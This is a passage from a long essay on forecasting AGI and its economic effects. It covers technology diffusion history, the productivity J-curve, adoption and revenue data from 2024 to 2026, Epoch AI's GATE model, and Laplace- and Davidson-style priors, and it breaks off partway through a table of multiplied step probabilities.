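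*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely across countries and technologies, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This is good evidence against applying electricity's timetable directly to AI. But an adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, which can happen long before most of the country's firms use it well.

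### The productivity J-curve

Even firms that use a technology well may look unproductive for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why. A general-purpose technology requires "a fundamental rethinking of the organization of production itself" (quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies*, 2019). Firms have to pay for that work, but official statistics often don't count its results as output.

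Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning how everyone works. Measured output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. This measure leaves out the value of the redesign, which is an investment much like a new machine. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to their old jobs and the firm produces 120 units a year. Measured productivity has gone from 1 unit per employee to 0.9 to 1.2, which looks like a J on a chart.

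Official statistics understate productivity growth during the investment. They overstate it later because they count the return on that investment as a free gain. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investments connected with computers would make US productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017.

Industries adopt a general-purpose technology at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models an economy in which one industry after another adopts the technology, producing a series of two-phase cycles before sustained growth begins.

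Forecasters should be careful with flat productivity figures, because they can occur when a valuable technology is in its early years or when a technology has been oversold. David favored a slow transition as the explanation for the computer paradox, but he also took overselling seriously. The J-curve explains why weak statistics don't refute optimism about AI, but optimists need other evidence, such as gains at individual firms that have finished reorganizing.

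### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will change the economy gradually. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent and act on its own.

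*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the premise that AI reaches the economy in separate stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage. The last column summarizes the main limits in the argument.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Research, and feedback from real use |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable and useful |
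| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Learning what the products are good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changing organizations, rules and habits |

The next premise is that fast progress at one stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the next. An AI that passes a bar exam has shown knowledge of the law, but lawyers also interview clients and notice what a document leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider benchmarks a poor measure of economic usefulness. AI's weaker results on real work at OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI support this premise.

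Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations and institutions can change only so fast, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In those fields, they expect use to lag capability by decades. Electrification supports their premise, although AI doesn't usually require a new building, and a company can start using it with an internet connection. But information systems may be harder to replace than factories. David's 1990 article pointed out that a firm's data and procedures don't wear out and force it to rebuild, as a factory eventually does.

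The conclusion also assumes that more capable AI will not remove these limits. The comparison with electricity is weakest here. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, so manufacturers had to wait for architects and engineers to learn how, one building at a time. AI that did all cognitive work as well as skilled people could plan the reorganization, write the new software and train the staff. People could also start new companies around it instead of reorganizing old ones. Safety trials, existing contracts, a shortage of robots and customers who preferred to deal with a person would still limit its use. The resulting delays might be long in medicine and short in advertising.

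Narayanan and Kapoor's reply concerns capability more than diffusion. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual idea of "superintelligent" AI incoherent. If that is right, there is less reason to expect AI to overcome the obstacles to its own adoption. But a reader who disagrees can accept everything the paper says about electricity and still expect much faster change. The history of diffusion therefore isn't independent evidence that AI will stay within these limits.

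*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but it isn't a reason to reject its premises.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, adds to their case by arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. This follows from the separate stages of technological change, because people must still build products and change institutions after a model crosses a threshold in the laboratory. The same reasoning doesn't apply to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research at once.

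Their July essay, *Could AI slow science?*, examines a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more without learning more. If AI increases the number of experiments or papers but not the number of useful discoveries, measures such as lines of code will exaggerate its effect on research. The concern is reasonable, but it should apply less to AI research than to fields where progress is harder to measure, because AI companies can check whether their models improve.

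### What slow diffusion does to a date

Slow diffusion delays the economic effects of AI. Whether it also delays AGI depends first on the definition.

| Milestone | Effect of slow diffusion |
|---|---|
| Automated coder or superhuman AI researcher | Almost none, because the company that builds the AI is its first user |
| High-level machine intelligence or full automation of labor, as AI Impacts defines them | None, because the survey asks only what is feasible |
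| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Some, because the system must be on sale at a limited price and a panel must recognize it |
| AI doing most of the work in the economy | The whole adoption period |

The same capability date can lead to very different adoption dates. Suppose AI can do most cognitive work in 2028, and by 2030 it is doing 10% of the work it could do. If it then spreads at the average pace of electric motors, it will do half of that work in about 2045 and 90% in 2061. If it spreads with a growth constant of 0.44 instead, it will do half in 2035 and 90% in 2040.

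Slow diffusion can also delay advances in capability if developers can improve AI only once people are using it. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to test them on real roads to find rare and dangerous situations, but could expand testing only as fast as safety allowed. Something similar could happen in medicine or management if the necessary knowledge isn't written down. If a hospital doesn't use AI, developers have no record of how it fails there. Slow adoption can also leave AI companies with less revenue to spend on chips.

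This dependence is probably weakest for AI research. An AI company can learn from its own code, experiments and staff, and it doesn't need to persuade another industry to cooperate. Someone who expects automated researchers in 2027 can therefore accept that most businesses will take decades to adapt. Slow adoption is a reason to expect AGI later if the automated researchers need years of experience in other workplaces to learn the remaining kinds of work.

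## Whether AI is spreading in the same way

More than a billion people use AI every week, yet its effect barely shows in national economic statistics. The number of people who use AI has grown much faster than the share of their work they do with it, and effects on output, pay and jobs lag behind both. Depending on the measure, AI can therefore appear to be spreading much faster than electricity did or at about the same speed.

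### Reach

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion, about one in seven people on earth. The total grew eightfold in about two years and then by about half in the following year, so growth is slowing, as expected from an S-shaped adoption curve.

In 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, 54.6% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up ten percentage points from a year earlier, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). By comparison, about 20% of American adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one in 1981, and about 30% used the internet by 1998, three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

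AI is clearly ahead of both, but its lead reflects its low cost more than its usefulness. A personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The size of the lead also depends on the starting date, since counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would make AI two years older.

### Intensity

Poleg, who tracks survey data collected by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 nearly four in ten employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from about three in ten in late 2024.

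Workers don't use AI for much of their work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI assistance at 5.7% at the end of 2025. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which parts of their jobs they use AI for. In 80% of occupations, and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers use it. But in only 40% of occupations, and for less than 3% of tasks, do at least half use it, according to Equitable Growth's summary.

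People who do similar work also differ widely in how many tasks they give to AI. Measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half of the variation between workers. Habit or employers' rules probably explain some of the rest, so AI use could grow a lot even if the models stopped improving.

Surveys of firms give lower figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

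These figures are not comparable with earlier ones because in November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead of in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the narrower wording, the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. Much of the apparent jump from 10% to 18% must come from the change in wording.

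The logistic formula turns these changes into a common measure of speed:

| US measure | Earlier | Later | Growth constant *k*, per year | Time from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% in 2024 | 54.6% in 2025 | 0.40 | 11 years |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | About 30% in late 2024 | Nearly 40% in mid-2026 | About 0.27 | About 16 years |
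| Firms that use AI, older question | 4.6% in early 2024 | 10% in September 2025 | About 0.5 | About 9 years |

Electric motors took 31 years to cover the same range in American factories. Their growth constant was 0.29 in the 1890s, about the same as AI's among workers today, but later fell by more than half. AI's early pace is therefore consistent with both a rapid transition and a slowdown like that of electrification.

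Firms that count as AI users may also have barely started using it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects* reports that in May 2026, 34% of surveyed businesses in its district said a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and another 25% were testing them.

### Effects on productivity, pay and jobs

Large effects on productivity would be surprising when use is this shallow. If AI assists 5.7% of work and saves a quarter of the time on it, the total saving is 1.4% of working hours. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, which ordinary swings in productivity growth could easily hide.

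The most careful study of pay and hours comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed people in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, then compared how these changed after ChatGPT's launch between chatbot users and similar people who didn't use them.

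Two years after the launch, they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Firms that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss people at a different rate from other firms.

The study first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The March 2026 version still finds small labor market effects but puts more emphasis on how work has changed. Of the people who used chatbots, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had also taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points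 higher than other workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganization before the benefit appears in statistics. That is plausible, but their data can't confirm it. Their financial records for firms end in 2022, so they could not check whether firms that used chatbots produced more. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect AI had on both groups. Most importantly, their data stop in December 2024 at the latest, before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own. The study is therefore weak evidence about the AI of late 2026, though it is strong evidence about early chatbots.

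Evidence from the United States is mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the occupations most exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. It also describes a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell about 6% from late 2022 to mid-2025, while employment of older people in those jobs grew. Humlum and Vestergaard find a similar decline among young Danes, but firms that adopted chatbots did not cause it, so something other than direct replacement by chatbots seems to be responsible there.

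National figures for late 2026 still show no large effect of AI on employment. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 and hiring had stalled. In December *Fortune* reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month. The bank also estimated that data center construction had added 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may have created more jobs than companies say it has cut.

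### The case that AI will break the pattern

The argument for faster diffusion starts from the premise that AI reaches people over networks and devices they already have, and that a better model reaches every customer on the day of its release. Electricity, by contrast, needed power stations and wires, and the early internet needed modems and cables. The user figures support this premise well.

Using AI also requires little new equipment. In Danish workplaces where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, whereas a factory worker in 1900 could not have brought in an electric motor from home. But only 7% of workers in those Danish workplaces used a chatbot daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided chatbots and training, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Workers who want to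 save time may choose such employers, so the gap probably overstates the effect of encouragement, but it suggests that individuals can start using AI without getting most of the benefit.

The most important premise is that AI can do its own integration work, which people had to do for electricity and computers. There is little evidence for this so far. In the Danish survey, fitting AI into existing work and overseeing it created new tasks for people. Current agents are far more capable than the chatbots of 2024, but no comparable study shows how much of the integration work they now do.

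### What could still slow it down

Even very capable AI would face some of the old obstacles, because reorganization depends on managers as well as technology. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that Europe lags well behind the United States in AI use, although the same models are available across much of both regions. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain an important part of the gap. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

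Liability matters more as AI begins to act on its own. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and that insurance may not cover the resulting losses. The company also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up. A firm that needs a person to approve each decision can work only as fast as that person.

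Regulation could reserve some work, such as judging court cases, for people. Automating physical work requires robots, which someone has to build and maintain. Public opposition has so far focused on data centers. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centers that CNBC counted. These votes limit where companies can build and don't restrict who may use AI, but opposition could spread to its use if many people lost their jobs.

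Each of these obstacles affects some industries more than others. Software companies can adopt AI without robots or a regulator's approval, and many already have. AI will probably spread through such industries in years and take decades in others, so a single adoption lag for the whole economy hides these differences. A date for AI doing most of the world's work depends on the slow industries, but revenue from the fast ones can pay for further development for some time.

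### AI company revenue

Revenue is a useful check on the surveys because it counts only paid use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Few if any companies of this size have grown so fast.

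When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. Anthropic's method inflates the total somewhat but can't explain a 3.5-fold rise in eight months.

You and Bye ask how much revenue growth comes from better models and how much from the spread of existing ones. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. Coding agents seem to have started another surge in late 2025. If each large improvement in the models starts a new wave of adoption, revenue can keep growing quickly as long as the models keep improving. Otherwise it should level off, as it has for other technology companies.

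OpenAI's revenue growth slowed in the fall. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, but insiders said customers had since stopped increasing their spending.

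Anthropic's revenue reportedly rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth slowed sharply, but revenue rising 47% every quarter would still be 4.7 times as high after a year.

OpenAI's standstill is only weak evidence that demand for AI has peaked, because it covers just two months, when GPT-6.2 had been poorly received and Google's newest model was gaining market share. OpenAI says that it is still "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The standstill does show that one company's revenue can stop growing while AI in general keeps improving, which matters because investors finance individual companies.

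### From slow adoption to a later AGI date

Revenue affects when AGI arrives because it pays for the compute that produces better AI, which brings in more revenue. Slow adoption can break this loop even if there are no technical obstacles.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The bills will arrive over several years, and Anthropic can pay them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors make up the difference.

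If revenue stopped growing, an AI company could use up its reserves within a year. Suppose a company has $130 billion in reserve, the amount OpenAI reportedly has, and this year it takes in $50 billion in revenue and spends $60 billion on compute. Next year it triples its compute spending to $180 billion. If revenue also triples, the company is $30 billion short, which it can easily cover. If revenue stays flat, it is $130 billion short, which uses up the entire reserve even without counting salaries.

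It would then depend on investors, who are most reluctant when growth has just stopped. Forlini reports that OpenAI was already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so investors are still interested in AI but have become more selective.

If weak revenue slowed the growth of compute from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would take twice as long to double. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, the time horizon would also take twice as long to double. Companies have already ordered chips and started building data centers for the next year or two, so weak revenue in 2027 would mostly affect models from 2028 or 2029 onward. Like other slowdowns in inputs, it therefore matters mainly for later AGI dates.

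Forecasters can also use revenue to measure AI's ability. The AI Futures Project observes that the leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extrapolates from this relationship to estimate revenue when an automated coder arrives. Expecting growth to slow, it assumed in August that Anthropic's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year.

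Suppose the milestone is $1 trillion in annual revenue. Starting from Anthropic's $65 billion in July 2026, sixfold annual growth would reach it in about a year and a half, in early 2028. If revenue only doubles each year, it would take nearly four years, until mid-2030. This method is weak because the threshold is a guess and revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for its customers. A bad year for sales would push the forecast back even if the models had improved on schedule.

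### GATE, a model of the whole loop

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, connects investment, automation and economic output. It has three parts, each of which feeds the next.

In the first part, society invests in chips, data centers and research on hardware and algorithms. This increases effective compute, but research has diminishing returns and expanding too quickly adds extra costs.

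The second part converts effective compute into automation. Larger training runs increase the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person.

The third part combines people, digital workers and other resources to produce output:

output = *A* × *T*^(1−α−μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

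*K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *F* is a resource in fixed supply such as land, and *A* is a constant for general productivity. α and μ set how much *K* and *F* matter. *T* is total labor input, which depends on the amount of work *T*ᵢ done on each task:

*T* = (average of *T*ᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, so tasks depend on one another and the scarcest ones limit the rest. Some of the output then goes back into AI investment, and the loop repeats.

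The formula shows how much the remaining human tasks limit growth. If AI automates a fraction *f* of tasks and supplies unlimited labor for them, while people move to the tasks that remain, total labor input rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1). If people can't change tasks, the factor is only (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ).

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, people change tasks | ρ = −0.65, people can't change tasks | ρ = −3, people change tasks |
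|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x | 2.5x |
| 90% | About 350x | About 35x | About 22x |

*GATE* uses −0.65 as its default. With −3, tasks depend on one another much more, and the gain halfway to full automation is less than half as large. Output rises by less than labor input in every case because it also requires capital and land.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the model's default settings, world output can grow more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then added more cautious assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers can't change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, compared with a recent average of about 3%.

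The timing depends mainly on how much compute full automation needs, and on how far that exceeds the amount at which AI first affects the economy. Nobody has good measurements of either. The returns to research and the cost of expanding chip production quickly are also important settings.

Epoch AI advises against treating the model's results as precise forecasts, and some are plainly unrealistic. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, while actual investment was a small fraction of that. Potlogea and Ho see the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that the model may leave out something that investors can see.

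Slow adoption is one likely candidate. *GATE* assumes that AI is put to work as soon as it is capable, without delays from contracts, regulation or reorganization, and that AI without a robot body can replace people at every task. A single imaginary planner makes all the investments and, in the default version, knows how they will turn out. The planner can therefore spend trillions before AI earns anything, while real companies have to show their investors some revenue first. The version with uncertain investors is closer to how real companies invest, because the investors revise their beliefs as they see how much AI can automate. But even that version can't be used to estimate how long a slow medical or legal system would delay AGI.

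The model is most useful for showing how strong the loop could be once AI is widely used. If AI could capture even a modest part of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor each year, money would be unlikely to limit compute for long. Slow adoption most threatens the trend before that point, when companies must pay for much larger data centers with revenue from a few industries.

### Progress with little outside use

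AI could also keep improving while the rest of the economy hardly uses it, because an AI company can use its own models for research. *GATE* largely leaves this case out, because software in its model can't improve explosively unless the whole economy also grows at extreme rates.

Anthropic still has to pay for compute, but it may already have enough money. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, not counting most of the $81 billion from its share sale. Its compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If that keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, these funds would cover it until early 2028, even without revenue. In practice, investors would object long before then, and Anthropic has salaries to pay, but it also brings in billions in revenue each month.

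The surveys of workers and firms are therefore almost irrelevant to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and so is a quarter of flat revenue at OpenAI. A company might even choose to sell less so that it can keep its best models for its own research, or run them on compute that could have served customers. Its revenue would then understate what its models can do.

AI companies can stay independent of the market only for a limited time. If automating research takes until the early 2030s, they will have spent their reserves several times over and will need customers who pay hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Anyone who expects AGI in the mid-2030s is therefore implicitly forecasting that AI will be among the world's largest industries well before AGI arrives.

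## How the assumptions combine into a range of dates

Few forecasters are certain about any of these assumptions. Someone might think that today's methods are probably enough, that AI may greatly speed up AI research, and that chips will become scarce around 2030. To turn these beliefs into a forecast, they have to give each one a probability, which is hardest when it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. They then work out when AGI would arrive in each case and use the probabilities to combine the results.

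### Dating a discovery nobody has made

The simplest method assumes a constant hazard rate *h*, so the discovery has the same chance in every year that starts without it. The chance that it still hasn't happened after *n* years is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If the discovery has a 5% chance of happening each year, it has an even chance of coming within 13.5 years and a 21% chance of taking more than 30. If the yearly chance is 2%, the discovery has an even chance of coming within 34 years.

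The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the rate of an event that has never happened. His *rule of succession* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after *N* failed attempts the next has a 1 ÷ (*N* + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year since the founding Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as an attempt to build AGI, 70 attempts had failed by the end of 2026. The chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The chance that the next *m* years also pass without AGI is 71 ÷ (71 + *m*), which has the same form as Lindy's law. The median wait is again about as long as the search so far, which puts the median arrival date in 2097.

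Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), made the same calculation with data up to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He then explained why the calculation shouldn't be trusted. Applied before any research had begun, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Simply counting each month, rather than each year, as an attempt raises the 91% to 99%.

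Davidson, who wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replaced Laplace's rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first attempt succeeds.
- The number of *virtual successes* sets how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition says what an attempt is, such as a year of work or a 1% increase in compute.

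If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the next attempt succeeds with probability

1 ÷ (*X* + *n* ÷ *v*).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with an initial chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten, so more virtual successes represent a firmer initial opinion.

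The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson chose it by looking at other ambitious projects. He considered technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. These gave him a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for a year of effort. With a value of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

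Other trial definitions give higher figures, because researcher numbers and compute have grown quickly and so pack more attempts into each year:

| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's combined estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. The estimate allows for some chance that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as AI that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human's cost.

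An 8% chance is far too low as a current forecast for AGI. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving, and Davidson meant people to start from its output and update on that evidence. The report's more lasting result is that decades of failure are only weak evidence against success soon. In this framework, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

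The method is better suited to predicting when a missing idea will be found, since there are no benchmark trends to extrapolate. Even then, the result depends mostly on which past discoveries the forecaster thinks are comparable.

### Two possible worlds in one forecast

The example below uses made-up numbers to show how a forecaster can combine a trend with a discovery. Let *p* be the chance that current methods are enough for AGI. If they are, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 90% by 2035, and 95% by 2040. If they aren't, someone has to find the missing idea, with a 5% chance of success each year from 2027, and developers then need three years to scale it up.

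A 5% annual chance implies an idea about as rare as modern deep learning, since Lindy's law gives a discovery of that size a 1-in-17 chance in the coming year. To have AGI by the end of year *Y*, someone must find the idea by the end of *Y* − 3, which allows *Y* − 2029 attempts. The overall probability is therefore

*p* × (chance if current methods are enough) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − 0.95^(*Y* − 2029)).

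| AGI by the end of | Current methods are enough | An idea is missing | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70% | 5% | 57% | 38% | 18% |
| 2035 | 90% | 26% | 77% | 58% | 39% |
| 2040 | 95% | 43% | 85% | 69% | 53% |
| 2050 | 95% | 66% | 89% | 80% | 72% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2027 | 2032 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Year it reaches 50% | 2029 | 2043 | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 |
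| Year it reaches 90% | 2035 | 2074 | 2053 | 2066 | 2072 |

The table spreads each probability evenly between the stated years and, for simplicity, leaves the second column at 95% after 2040.

The three forecasters in the last columns differ only in *p*. Their medians are nine years apart and their 90% dates 19 years apart, but their 10% dates are only two years apart. Even the forecaster who thinks current methods will probably fail has to take AGI before 2030 seriously, because that forecaster still gives those methods a one-in-five chance of succeeding.

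The table also shows that the annual chance of finding the idea affects the median date more when *p* is low. At *p* = 0.2, raising that chance from 5% to 10% moves the median from 2039 to 2035, and lowering it to 2% moves the median to 2054. At *p* = 0.5, the median is 2032 with a 10% chance and 2035 with a 2% chance. At *p* = 0.8, the median is in 2030 for all three values.

### An early peak and a long tail

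At *p* = 0.5, AGI has about an 11% chance of arriving in each year up to 2030, if it hasn't arrived before. The rate falls to about 8% in the early 2030s, 6% in the late 2030s and under 5% in the 2040s. Nothing in the example gets harder over time, and the chance of finding the missing idea stays the same every year. The overall rate falls because each year without AGI is evidence that current methods are not enough. By the end of 2030, a forecaster who started at 50% should have lowered *p* to

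(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%.

Four years without AGI would then have moved the median seven years, from 2033 to 2040, even for a forecaster who had made no mistake in 2026.

Slower growth in inputs would make the peak sharper. Fivefold annual growth in compute amounts to about 160 successive 1% increases a year, while the 1.5-fold growth that Todd fears from 2029 amounts to only about 40. If each increase has the same chance of producing AGI, as Davidson's compute definition assumes, the hazard rate would fall by about three-quarters. A forecaster can therefore expect the hazard rate to decline because progress will slow, because years without AGI are informative, or both.

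Uncertainty about the speed of progress also stretches the late side of a forecast more than the early side, even when progress is equally likely to be faster or slower by the same amount. The ten-work-year time horizon from the earlier slowdown example was 9.5 doublings away in November 2026. At two doublings a year, reaching it takes 4.75 years. Three doublings a year would shorten that by 1.6 years, while one doubling a year would lengthen it by 4.75 years.

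Real forecasts have the same shape. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) runs many simulations, each with a different combination of settings, and counts how many have reached a milestone by each year. In December 2025, after adjusting the results for what the model left out, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The middle date is five years after the early one and more than 50 years before the late one.

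Lifland moved the model's 90% date from 2062 to 2085, and also moved the median later, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. That seems right for the 90% date, since a model can't include obstacles that nobody has thought of. It is a weaker reason to move the median, because unknown mistakes can also make a model's dates too late, and the November 2026 evidence on faster research surprised Lifland's group in that direction.

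### Adding a delay for adoption

A forecast of economic effects needs one more assumption, the time between a capability and its wide use. The earlier adoption example, in which AI could do most cognitive work in 2028, had AI doing half of that work seven years later if it spread quickly and 17 years later if it spread like electric motors. Adding these delays to the medians above gives the following dates:

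| Chance that current methods are enough | Median for AGI | AI does half the work, fast adoption | AI does half the work, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2030 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 50% | 2033 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 20% | 2039 | 2046 | 2056 |

Here the speed of adoption affects the date of economic effects about as much as the entire disagreement over methods does. Someone who is confident in current methods but expects slow adoption gives almost the same date as someone who doubts current methods but expects fast adoption. A reader who sees only their economic forecasts could wrongly conclude that they agree on the assumptions.

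A forecaster who is unsure about adoption can't just average the delays. If each delay is equally likely and *p* is 0.5, the median is 2047. This is later than 2045, the midpoint between the two dates, because the late tail for AGI and the slow adoption case add to each other.

However, the table probably makes the late dates too late. It applies the same delay whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2049, but by 2049 firms would have had 20 more years to reorganize around weaker AI, so the delay should be shorter.

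### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

The delay is one example of a more general problem, that the assumptions depend on one another. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered it in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and is already in use on a large scale.

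| Step needed by 2043 | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
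| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
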